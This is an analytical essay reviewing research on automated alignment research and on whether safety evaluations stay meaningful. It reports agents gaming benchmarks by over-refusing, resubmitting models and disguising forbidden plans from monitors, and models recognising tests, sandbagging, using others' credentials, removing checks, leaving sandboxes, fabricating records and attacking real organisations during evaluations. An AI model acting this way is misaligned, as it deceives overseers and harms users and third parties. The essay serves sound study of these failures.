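The agents knew which benchmarks they had to improve but never saw the test questions. Each failure also had a held-out benchmark that only the evaluator could read. Finally, the researchers used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in a target model. A judge, also a language model, rates the worst thing the target does in each conversation from 1 to 10, where 10 is most harmful. In the main experiments, nobody used the Petri ratings to choose a method.

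### How the score works

For each benchmark, the researchers calculate what share of the gap to a perfect score the training closed. If a model is honest 50% of the time before training and 80% afterwards, it has gained 30 of a possible 50 percentage points, so the training closed 60% of the gap.

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of the shares' product. Shares of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 have a geometric mean of about 0.36, slightly below their ordinary average of 0.4. But if one benchmark doesn't improve, the geometric mean is zero, even when the other two shares are 0.9 and the ordinary average is 0.6. An agent therefore has to improve every benchmark to score above zero.

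Improvements on a single benchmark hardly carried over to others. When one team of agents optimised for one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap. On one related benchmark the method closed only 2%, and on another it made the model worse, widening the gap by 12%. Three more teams each optimised for a different jailbreak benchmark. All three improved on their own benchmark but gained almost nothing on average on the ones they hadn't seen.

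A model can also easily do well on the jailbreak tests by refusing everything. These three teams worked under an additional check for this, and some of the methods it rejected had left the model answering as few as 6% of harmless requests.

### Did the models become safer?

In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, agents improved the scores for all ten alignment failures, each measured with several benchmarks. They closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% of the gap. The top method on each leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark in all ten cases. The researchers then chose the leading method with the best held-out result and applied it to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The gains held up, and the Petri audits found less bad behaviour in almost every comparison.

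The audits also show how much a benchmark can overstate an improvement. The table gives the average harm rating for methods at different leaderboard positions, for the two failures the researchers examined this way.

| Method | Deception (harm, 1–10) | Prompt injection (harm, 1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
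| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Reported method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The reported method for deception closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. In the audit, it lowered the harm rating from 7.5 to 5.7, less than 30% of the way to the best possible rating of 1. The difference between the two results is probably partly because the judge rated only the worst moment of each conversation, which is a harsher standard than an average over questions. For prompt injection, the audit rating moved about 86% of the way to the best rating.

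In both cases, a method from the middle of the leaderboard did about as well in the audit as the reported one. The later hours of optimisation may therefore have improved little except the benchmark scores. Chen, Wen and Kirchner are cautious about this conclusion because they audited only four methods per failure. Another possibility is that models this small can't become much safer without losing other abilities.

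The agents' freedom to change how the model learned seems to have mattered more than their choice of data, at least for sycophancy. When they could only train the model to imitate example answers, they closed at most 6% of the gap, even with complete freedom to create examples. They closed 19% when they could also train the model to match the answer probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, and 26% with no restrictions on the method. Each figure comes from a single run.

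In a separate experiment, twelve agents spent a week on each of two larger open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. This time they worked on ten kinds of harm at once, and their score came from Petri. The average harm rating fell from 6.2 to 4.9 on the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 on the larger one. Fixing one problem rarely made another much worse, but refusing harmless requests was again an easy way to improve the score. The top submission for the smaller model scored more than twice as high as the eventual winner, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too much. Without that check, the loop would have selected a less helpful model and recorded a large safety improvement.

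### Can a weaker model align a stronger one?

In all these experiments, a strong model worked on weaker ones. A laboratory that wants each generation to help align the next needs weaker models to work on stronger ones. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to work on, taken from before most of its alignment training. The gap in capability was small, since Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the early Opus scored 158.

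Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't change the training method. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit covering ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full production training, closed 72%.

This comparison favours Sonnet 5, which optimised for the audit and was then judged on its best result. Anthropic's production training presumably didn't optimise for the audit, and it has to shape a lot of behaviour that the audit doesn't cover. Anthropic describes the winning solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but that figure is less meaningful because the two procedures have different aims.

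The researchers also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This gap is serious because self-play on coding tasks was enough to weaken safety in the models that Shao and colleagues studied. A laboratory would want to know whether it could apply the 2,400 examples once or would have to repeat the work after every round of capability training.

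### Agents against human researchers

For comparison, the team recruited 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. The researchers submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, and had up to eight hours for each. The team implemented the ideas and trained models on three random seeds. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

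The contest was very uneven because the agents tested about 150 methods per failure and could learn from each result, while the people wrote down one method and never saw a score. The agents' best score is also partly luck, since it was the highest of about 150 noisy scores. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge both problems and don't treat this as a direct comparison. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero. But an idea gets a zero if it fails to improve even one benchmark, so a researcher who could have run the idea once might have fixed it quickly.

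In Anthropic's results for deception, the agents' lead over people depends heavily on whether one compares averages or best results. Its chart shows the agents closing 85% of the gap, averaged over the final results of several runs, and people closing 20%, averaged over six ideas. But Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which means that this proposal closed more than 60% of the gap.

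The two leading ideas on deception were very similar. Both train the model to answer the same way with or without pressure. The agent's main refinement was to add pairs of prompts that are identical except that one contains a true statement and the other a false one. The model learns to correct the false statement and accept the true one, so it doesn't just learn to contradict people.

The researchers also tested whether starting from a human idea helps. They gave agents one in 30 new runs, let them choose their own direction in 30 others, and got similar results. They suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. I think the result supports a narrower claim, that one more human idea adds little once people have defined the problem, chosen the benchmarks and published a literature on it. The literature did seem to help. In a test on sycophancy without internet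 access, agents with a survey of published methods closed 29% of the gap and agents without one closed 21%, though each figure comes from one run. In the weak-to-strong study, agents also did better when people gave each of them a different broad direction.

### What the checks could miss

The capability check used 200 or 300 questions each on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. A method failed only if the model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests fell entirely below the original model's interval. With so few questions, the check could miss any drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points, such as a fall from 70% to 60%.

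Scores for following instructions fell in all ten reported models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any single drop could be noise, but if rises and falls were equally likely and independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in 1,000 times. The ten runs used the same questions and shared some starting models, so the true odds are less extreme, but a real loss still seems much more likely than chance. The model trained against reward hacking also lost 10 points in mathematics.

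Chen, Wen and Kirchner report these losses in an appendix and explain that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged. The appendix contradicts Anthropic's summary, which says that the agents improved the benchmarks "without degrading capabilities".

After the runs, the researchers also used an AI monitor to look for cheating. It found attempts in 39 of 1,601 trajectories (records of the agents' work), or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. In ten, it used training data that imitated the format of a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitors. Some trajectories included more than one of these. One of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

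The true rate could be higher, because 2.4% counts only the cheating the monitor found. Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, reviewed and confirmed each case. It could read the agents' written reasoning, where the model still tends to reveal its intentions. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating but warns that this might not be true of future models.

The study exists as a blog post and a paper, and the blog post makes stronger claims. The blog post is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, while the paper's title omits "reliably" and restricts the claim to "well-characterized" failures. Several statements in the blog post that the methods preserve capability appear in the paper with the qualifier "largely". Only the paper's abstract describes the human methods as "one-shot".

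The blog also says "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The paper says only that evaluations chosen in advance, rather than open-ended human judgement, decide this. The paper's wording is more accurate, because language models grade some of the benchmarks, and people approved each benchmark after reading about 25 questions and 25 answers. A person's mistake at that stage affects every method the agents then test.

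### How honest agents could mislead people

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute are much less optimistic about handing over alignment research as a whole. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents does the research needed to align the next one. The research has to end in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not covertly pursuing a hidden objective, or "scheming". If the assessment is good enough, developers deploy the model, and it joins the research on its own successor.

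They argue that this plan could produce a convincing but badly wrong assessment even if no agent tries to deceive anyone. Developers can't safely put an advanced model in a position to cause serious harm and watch what it does, so they have to study proxies, such as its answers in honesty tests, and judge what the results imply for real use. Bowkis and colleagues consider making this judgement a hard-to-supervise task, meaning that it lacks clear success criteria and human judgement on it is systematically flawed. An agent that learns such a task from human feedback will learn to make the mistakes that people approve of.

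Human researchers make these mistakes too, but in most fields later work corrects them. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, an idea physicists gave up after experiments and the theory of relativity. Alignment researchers may not have time to correct such an error. If a safety assessment is too optimistic, developers could deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the flaw.

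Several things could make agents' errors harder to catch than people's. Training for human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that reviewers don't expect. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. Agents can produce more research than people have time to read carefully, and they may eventually rely on arguments that no person can follow. And if agents design the metrics as well as optimise for them, a flaw in one metric will affect all later research that uses it.

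The evidence for this argument is indirect. Bowkis and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. These figures show that agents produce misleading work under pressure. But people caught these errors, so the figures don't measure how many people would miss.

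### A hundred results that count as three

A safety assessment can also go wrong when every study behind it is sound. Suppose n results are equally precise and the errors in each pair have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. With 100 results and a correlation of 0.3, this is 100/(1 + 99 × 0.3), or about 3. The first ten results already carry the weight of 2.7 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would never exceed 3.33. If each result has a typical error of 10 points, a reader who treats all 100 as independent will expect their average to be off by about 1 point. The typical error is really 5.5 points. So agents that write a hundred studies instead of ten add very little, unless the new studies could be wrong for different reasons.

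Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all support the claim that a model isn't scheming, and all rely on the same theory of how agents behave. Suppose the chance of scheming is 20% before anyone reads the papers. Each paper would always support the claim if it were true, and would support it a third of the time if it were false. If the errors are independent, ten favourable papers reduce the chance of scheming to about 1 in 236,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case all ten papers would support the claim whether or not it was true. The chance of scheming is then about 1 in 41, and further papers that rely on the same theory would hardly change it.

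Agents are especially likely to produce correlated work, because copies of one model share the same weights and training. In the ten-failure study, Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and reviewed the suspected cheating, while Sonnet 4.6 both conducted and judged the Petri audits. If Claude models all tend to miss some kind of deception, several of the study's checks could miss it. The held-out benchmarks and the larger target models provide more independent evidence, though people at the same company chose them.

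### Where the two papers disagree

The two papers mostly concern different tasks. Bowkis and colleagues describe optimising for alignment metrics as an early stage of automation, in which people still make the most important judgements. Their argument doesn't imply that agents will fail to reduce sycophancy on a benchmark. Chen, Wen and Kirchner cite this argument as a reason to choose failures that people can already measure, and they say that their results may not generalise to research that is hard to supervise. They don't claim that an agent could decide whether a model is safe to deploy.

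Chen, Wen and Kirchner disagree with Bowkis and colleagues about how much judgement a benchmark removes. They consider this kind of research comparatively safe to automate because the evaluations settle whether a fix works. Bowkis and colleagues had already argued that tasks which look clear-cut contain many small judgement calls, such as which behaviour to test and how to interpret the result. The ten-failure study supports Bowkis and colleagues on this point. Its conclusions about deception depend heavily on whether one looks at the benchmarks or the audit, and its capability check passed models that had probably become worse at following instructions. But the researchers found these problems themselves by running additional tests on small models. That is some evidence that people can still supervise this kind of work, at least while the tests need few resources and the models are harmless.

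In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith argues that a lot of empirical alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He is more worried about other kinds of alignment research. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the paper objected that normal science also depends on conceptual work, and that some empirical alignment studies probably don't measure what their authors think they measure. If the commenter is right, running more experiments won't be enough, because someone has to work out which of them measure the right thing.

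### Can training or supervision close the gap?

Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to train agents for work that people can't grade reliably. One is to train them on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it would then be good at designing new ones. But it would learn only about the kind of honesty that the existing tests measure. Someone would also have to judge the new tests to find out whether the skill had carried over, and the easier task was chosen because new tests are hard to judge.

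Researchers could study this problem with tasks whose answers are already known. They could train an agent under non-expert supervision on tasks that are hard for most people to judge but easy for an expert, then have an expert check its work. They could also give an agent the early records of a project that finished after the agent's training data ends, then compare its conclusions with the project's actual ones. Such experiments might show which skills carry over, though the known answers would all come from problems that people had managed to solve.

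The other approach, which researchers call scalable oversight, is to improve the supervision. Most proposals break a difficult judgement into parts that people can check. In a debate, for example, two agents argue over an answer until a person has to judge only one disputed step. Some of these steps will still be hard, such as deciding how relevant an experiment on a small model is to a much larger one. Bowkis and colleagues think that breaking up the task helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often the parts are easier in alignment research. Existing methods also don't cover how to combine uncertain answers when their errors are correlated.

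One of their suggestions is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from these studies alone, and the more accurate its predictions, the higher the new studies would score. Reviewers would have less to read and fewer correlated results to combine. However, the new studies could score well and still preserve a mistake that ran through all the original research.

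Weak-to-strong training is another attempt to get good results from poor supervision. Wen and colleagues argue that a general solution would let developers make progress on problems whose outcomes nobody can grade. But in their experiment the researchers had the correct labels, so they could see that the agents' methods worked on the chat data, that one of them failed on code, and that another made no clear difference in production. Without known answers, they couldn't have told these outcomes apart.

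Bowkis and colleagues also propose having one group of agents hide errors in a collection of research papers while people, with help from other agents, try to find them. This seems like the most useful experiment to do first because it would measure how often people miss agents' errors, where the evidence for their argument is weakest.

### Will alignment research fall behind?

Even reliable agents might not work fast enough. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* describes the challenge as a race between two feedback loops. At every stage, safety work has to either stay ahead of capability work or hold it back.

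Lermen expects automation to favour capability research because it is easier to score. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, raises the further concern that alignment may lack tasks where researchers can safely try something and learn from the outcome, because the outcome that would settle the matter may be the disaster they are trying to prevent.

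Alignment experiments may also take longer. The agents in the ten-failure study could test about 150 methods because each needed only 30 minutes of training and a short evaluation. Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect some harder failures to appear only when a model works on a task for days. If each test took two days, five agents in parallel would need 60 days to test 150 methods. Rare or new failures may have no benchmark, which leaves the agents with nothing to optimise. The researchers suggest training a model to predict which failures the next generation of models will have, and letting it practise on earlier generations.

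Carlsmith finds some comfort in the fact that problems with evaluation slow down capability research too. Companies have strong commercial reasons to solve them, and alignment researchers could use the solutions. But he cautions that the solutions may not be good enough for alignment, because mistakes may do less harm in other fields. The solutions may also arrive after most of the time for alignment research has gone.

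The experiments at Anthropic suggest that alignment research isn't slow in general. An agent can reduce measured sycophancy about as fast as it can raise a mathematics score, using the same kind of loop. How much agents speed up research depends on how much of the work people can score. Suppose people can score half of alignment research and 90% of capability research, and agents do all the scored work almost instantly. Alignment research could then go at most twice as fast as before, while capability research could go up to ten times as fast. These shares are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

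Wen and colleagues hope that automation will free researchers to work on vaguer problems that need human judgement. The twofold limit in this example already assumes that all the researchers switch to those problems. To go faster, they would need agents to help with work that nobody can score, where errors are hardest to catch. Otherwise, alignment research could keep up only if developers slowed their capability work.

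## Can safety evaluations stay meaningful?

Developers can slow down in time only if they know when a model has become too risky to train further, use or release. They find out mostly through evaluations, which are sets of tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Suppose a company is deciding whether a new model may run its training jobs unsupervised, and it tests whether the model stops at the limits of its permissions. The result is useful only if the model behaves in the test as it would on a real job. The test must also separate riskier models from safer ones and finish before the company decides. The result shouldn't depend on the judgement of the model or company being tested. Automated research makes all of this harder, though it also gives testers better tools.

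Some safety tests measure the wrong behaviour even when the model doesn't recognise them as tests. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* describes advice that Anthropic published in November. Counting refusals, for example, rewards a model that turns away even people in crisis. Single-question tests miss how people extract harmful information gradually over several messages. Developers can fix both flaws by writing better tests, but a test that the model recognises is harder to fix.

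### When a model recognises a test

Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, warns that a deceptive model with this ability could look harmless in testing and behave differently once deployed.

Models' ability to recognize tests seems to grow during training. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that a model's explicit awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a rise at Anthropic from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures come from different tests, so they aren't comparable. The paper also cites a finding that OpenAI's o3 began to reason about how it was being assessed after reinforcement learning aimed purely at capability. A research loop that rewards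 only capability could therefore make a model better at spotting tests without anyone intending it.

Li and colleagues directly measured how well 12 models could tell evaluations from real use. They collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model read a record and answered up to five questions about it, such as whether the interaction seemed to serve a real need or to assess the model. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model because a fixed set made some models look less able to tell the difference than they were.

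The score, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 12 models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. For each of the three big American companies, the newest model tested scored higher than the older ones. None of the 12 is from the latest generation, so current models may do better.

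Part of the score may come from cues that have little to do with safety tests. About three quarters of the evaluation records were chats, many of them short quiz questions, while the real records included a larger share of coding sessions. A model could earn part of its score by guessing that quizzes are tests. The experiment also measured only what models can recognise when asked directly. Li and colleagues treat this as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted, but that holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

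A score of about 0.88 fits a model that recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 20% of real tasks for tests. Suppose such a model breaks a rule in 10% of the cases it classifies as real and never in the cases it classifies as tests. In testing, it classifies 20% of cases as real, so it breaks the rule 2% of the time. In real use, it classifies 80% as real, so it breaks the rule 8% of the time. The test understates the problem fourfold but still detects it. If the model improves to recognise 95% of tests and mistake 5% of real tasks for tests, the rates become 0.5% in testing and 9.5% in real use, and the test understates the problem 19-fold.

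Agents can also investigate their surroundings. In April, the UK's AI Security Institute described putting an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment for testing. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the Institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and worked out a timeline of some of the Institute's research.

### Awareness can also make a model look worse

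A study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen at OpenAI, published on 3 November, found that all six models it tested were worse at respecting warnings in the test than in similar situations in anonymised records of real work with Codex. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). This is the opposite of what we would expect if models behaved better when they think someone is testing them.

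The models' written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases, depending on the model, and in 5% to 24% of real cases. Success seems to have depended more on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly inferred that it tested respect for warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it tested resistance to prompt injection. In the latter case, they presumably mistook the warning for an attacker's instruction and ignored it. The comparison doesn't prove that the wrong guess caused the failures, because confusing cases might produce both. Hsu and Arnesen also caution that they could match test cases to real ones only roughly.

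OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* also reports that models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. The test was therefore somewhat useful for comparing models, even though it gave the wrong estimate of how often each one misbehaved. That might be enough for an automated research loop picking the safer of two candidates, but a decision about whether to release a model depends on the actual rate.

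Even the comparison could fail once a loop selects for the score. Suppose a model always makes one of the two guesses above and succeeds at the rates in the study. It scores 42% if it guesses the purpose correctly half the time, and 57% if it learns to guess correctly 90% of the time, although it is no more likely to respect a warning after either guess. The loop would record a 15-point safety improvement that real users might not see.

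Anthropic looks for evaluation awareness in a model's internal activity as well as in its words. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviews each record from an automated audit, and a judge model rates from 1 to 10 how strongly awareness shaped the audited model's behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the records for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, meaning that awareness influenced a substantive choice. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

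As cheema points out, Anthropic says little or nothing about how the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. The audit understates the risk if the awareness made the model more careful, but could overstate it if the model misread the tests, as OpenAI's models seem to have done. One could estimate the effect by suppressing the internal signs of awareness and rerunning the same tests. Li and colleagues cite several experiments, including one by Anthropic, in which altering these signs changed safety-relevant behaviour.

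### If the reasoning becomes harder to read

Much of this evidence comes from a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. Researchers read it to find out whether the model suspects it is being tested, plans to cheat or is deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). In Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures, for example, the monitor that caught cheating agents could read their chains of thought.

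Models' written reasoning may be becoming less useful for safety evaluations. OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning became harder to monitor. *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy paper from the think tank IAPS, warns that competition may also push developers towards designs that abandon human-readable reasoning. It recommends minimum standards for readability and a way to verify that companies meet them.

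A model's written reasoning is already an incomplete guide to whether it recognises a test, because it can do so without writing that it has. Li and colleagues note that models that don't reason in writing before they answer mention a test less than 1% of the time, though their behaviour doesn't clearly suggest that they are unaware. So when mentions of testing fall from one model to the next, the new model may be less aware of tests or may just write about them less. A loop that selected for fewer mentions could produce either result, though removing the mentions is probably easier than removing the awareness.

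Tools that read a model's internal activity avoid some of this problem, but they require access to the model's weights. The leading American companies keep their weights private, so outsiders usually have to rely on what the developer reports.

### Telling one model from another

METR measures capability with a "time horizon". It times skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds in half its attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR published three widely different horizons, because the result depended on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated.

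For example, suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that each take a person a day. It completes 40 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 30. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 40% of the time and its horizon is shorter than a day. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70%. If the evaluator discards the cheating attempts, the rate is 40 out of 70, or 57%. At either of these higher rates, the horizon is longer than a day. None of the three rates is simply correct, because the model might have completed some of the 30 tasks it cheated on honestly if it had tried.

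Cheating is common enough to affect other tests too. In July the AI Security Institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

METR also has too few long tasks, and considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current set. When a model completes nearly everything in a test, the results can't show whether its successor is slightly better or far better. Long tasks are slow to replace because someone has to build each one and pay skilled people to attempt it to measure how long it takes.

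Evaluators usually cap how much computing an agent may use on each attempt, and this cap can also change the comparison. The AI Security Institute found that raising it changes how capable models appear, how difficult a task they can solve, and how fast the best models seem to improve. If newer models make better use of extra computing, a fixed cap could hide much of the progress between generations.

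As models get safer, evaluators also need many more test cases to find out whether a change has doubled the remaining risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two models at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 200 test cases per model if the models misbehave 20% and 10% of the time. If they misbehave 1% and 0.5% of the time, it takes about 4,700 per model.

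### When models mark the work

With thousands of test cases, people can't read every answer, so other models grade most of them. Suppose a grader catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. A model that gives harmful answers 2% of the time will appear to give them 6.7% of the time, because most of the flags are false alarms. If an update halves the true rate to 1%, the measured rate falls only to about 5.9%.

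The measured rate would fall just as far if the model stayed equally harmful but the grader began missing half the harmful answers instead of a tenth. This could happen if an update made the harm subtler, or if the grader came from the same family as the model and failed to recognize the same kinds of harm. Anthropic recommends checking AI graders against human experts. The experts should also read answers that the grader passed, to find out how many harmful ones it misses.

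Models that write test material can also distort the results. In *EvalDetectBench*, the model that produced a record of real use accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like the record seemed. Every judge rated records from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The judges rated records from their own model family about the same as records from others, so this wasn't simply favouritism. The effect was large enough to change which model appeared most aware of tests, and an evaluator who used records from only one family might never notice it.

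Companies also use their models to measure how far they have automated their own research. Anthropic estimates that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development, based on ratings by its own models. The ratings may well be accurate, but if Claude tends to overrate its own contribution, a new version could change the estimate without any change in who does the work. Human reviewers could check for this by rating a random sample of the same records.

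Much safety testing still happens inside the companies that build the models, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Outside testers depend on the companies' cooperation, and in Britain the AI Security Institute can't legally compel a company to share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September, the Institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites reports that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until a US review. By 12 October the Institute was again testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

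This dependence could make an evaluator reluctant to publish bad news, though the Institute has published some. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software that they rely on.)

### Finishing before the decision

That report appeared more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra. OpenAI may have seen the results earlier, but other people couldn't consider them before the release.

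METR's investigation of Anthropic's research took eleven weeks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, less than nine weeks apart. Examining a whole company's research is a bigger job than testing one model, but an investigation that thorough would not fit between releases this close together. IAPS thinks outside evaluators now get too little time and access for rigorous tests. The British AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* on how AI is used to build AI warns that faster research could also outpace developers' ability to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards.

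More computing power can shorten some tests. Suppose an evaluator runs the 4,700 cases from the earlier example on a new model, and each case takes eight hours. The test takes over two weeks with 100 cases running at once, and less than two days with 1,000. But adding machines cannot shorten a single long task, so failures that appear only after days of work will remain slow to test for.

Safety evaluations also need to finish earlier than they used to. Companies could once treat public release as the main decision, but they now use new models in their own research first. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) warns that these research agents have insider-level access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models, and that someone who compromised one could subtly influence later systems. A test finished before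 release but after a month of internal use would come too late to prevent this.

### What automation adds to testing

Automation lets testers make more attempts to find a failure. OpenAI gives auditing agents a lot of computing power and has them search for ways to make a model misbehave. Infobae reports that these agents found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing checks that blocked their progress, trying to leave a sandbox to recover lost data, and fabricating records without telling the user. In February the AI Security Institute introduced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests. The institute used this method against the best-defended systems.

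Accepting these discoveries doesn't require much trust in the agent that made them, because a person can read the record and see that the model used someone else's credentials. An agent's report that it found nothing is much harder to check, because the model may be safe or the agent may have searched badly.

A large number of clean results is still useful evidence, even if the model recognises most tests. When n independent tests show no failures, one can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, so 300 tests give a limit of 1%. If the model recognises 80% of them and always behaves well when it does, only 60 tests are informative, and the limit on its failure rate in unrecognised cases rises to 5%. If automation makes it possible to run 30,000 tests, 6,000 are informative and the limit falls to 0.05%, which is lower than the 1% limit from 300 tests with no recognition.

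This calculation assumes that the tests a model fails to recognise are a fair sample of the situations that matter, which may not be true. It is easy to make an ordinary coding task look real, but an opportunity to steal a company's model weights might look staged every time. In that case, evaluators could learn a lot from 30,000 tests about how the model behaves in ordinary coding, but very little about whether it would steal the weights.

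Automation can also help make tests more realistic. *EvalDetectBench* works with any test built for Inspect, the AI Security Institute's open-source testing software, so developers can check how recognisable a new test is before using it. OpenAI researchers have also built tests from real conversations by removing the last answer and having the model under test write a new one, which is much quicker than inventing a scenario. However, when Li and colleagues replaced as many as nine messages, the original model's style still affected the judges. OpenAI adds that inconsistent responses from simulated tools can give such a test away, and that a test which seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

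Other tools should save evaluators time, though the AI Security Institute's brief announcements don't measure how much. The Institute has released optstop, which stops a test once the estimate is precise enough, and Transect, which helps people follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the record. It has also used advanced models to look for security mistakes in its own research platform.

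### Safer tests may look less real

Evaluations have become a source of risk. During one of the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, agents with internet access took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The Institute had given them this access to match the tools of a real attacker. It reported the incident in August and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. By 1 October, when it published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it could resume most testing. It had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. Anthropic has also temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access.

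These precautions seem necessary, but they may make tests less informative. An agent that finds most of the internet missing has a clue that it is in a test, and an evaluator can't learn how the agent would use tools it doesn't have. Building a convincing imitation of the internet would help with both problems, but it would take more work before each test and create more chances for an inconsistency to reveal the test.

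The AI Security Institute set out its wider priorities on 12 October in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It argues that recent progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk and oversee their most capable systems, especially because risks now appear during development. It wants to work with developers on new technical practices and controls, which could later become formal standards, but it does not propose to make them mandatory.

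Watching models during development could fill some of the gap between tests and real use. OpenAI tracks signs of misalignment throughout reinforcement learning and uses them to decide whether to continue or change a training run. It also studies how its models behave in real work, including inside the company. Real work has no staged scenario for a model to recognise, although OpenAI's models sometimes suspected they were being tested there too. But failures in real work can cause actual harm, and a rare failure may not appear until the model has been in use for months.

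## Do automated researchers narrow the range of ideas?

Evaluations can test only the models that a loop produces, so they can't show whether a method it never tried would have worked better. A loop that keeps refining one idea may raise its score for a long time and still miss a better idea that refinement can't reach.

The range of ideas can narrow within a single search, across laboratories whose agents run on similar models, or across a whole field that concentrates on a few topics. Evidence about one of these levels doesn't settle whether narrowing happens at the others. For example, a hundred narrow searches can together cover a wide range of ideas if each is narrow in a different way.

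### Counting approaches

Most tests of AI research ideas score each idea separately for novelty or feasibility, so they can't detect repetition. If an agent submitted the same novel idea 100 times in different words, a judge who compared each version only with the published literature would give all 100 top marks for novelty, just as it would for 100 unrelated novel ideas. To detect the repetition, the judge would have to compare the ideas with one another. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, only 38% reported any method of verifying novelty, even for single ideas.

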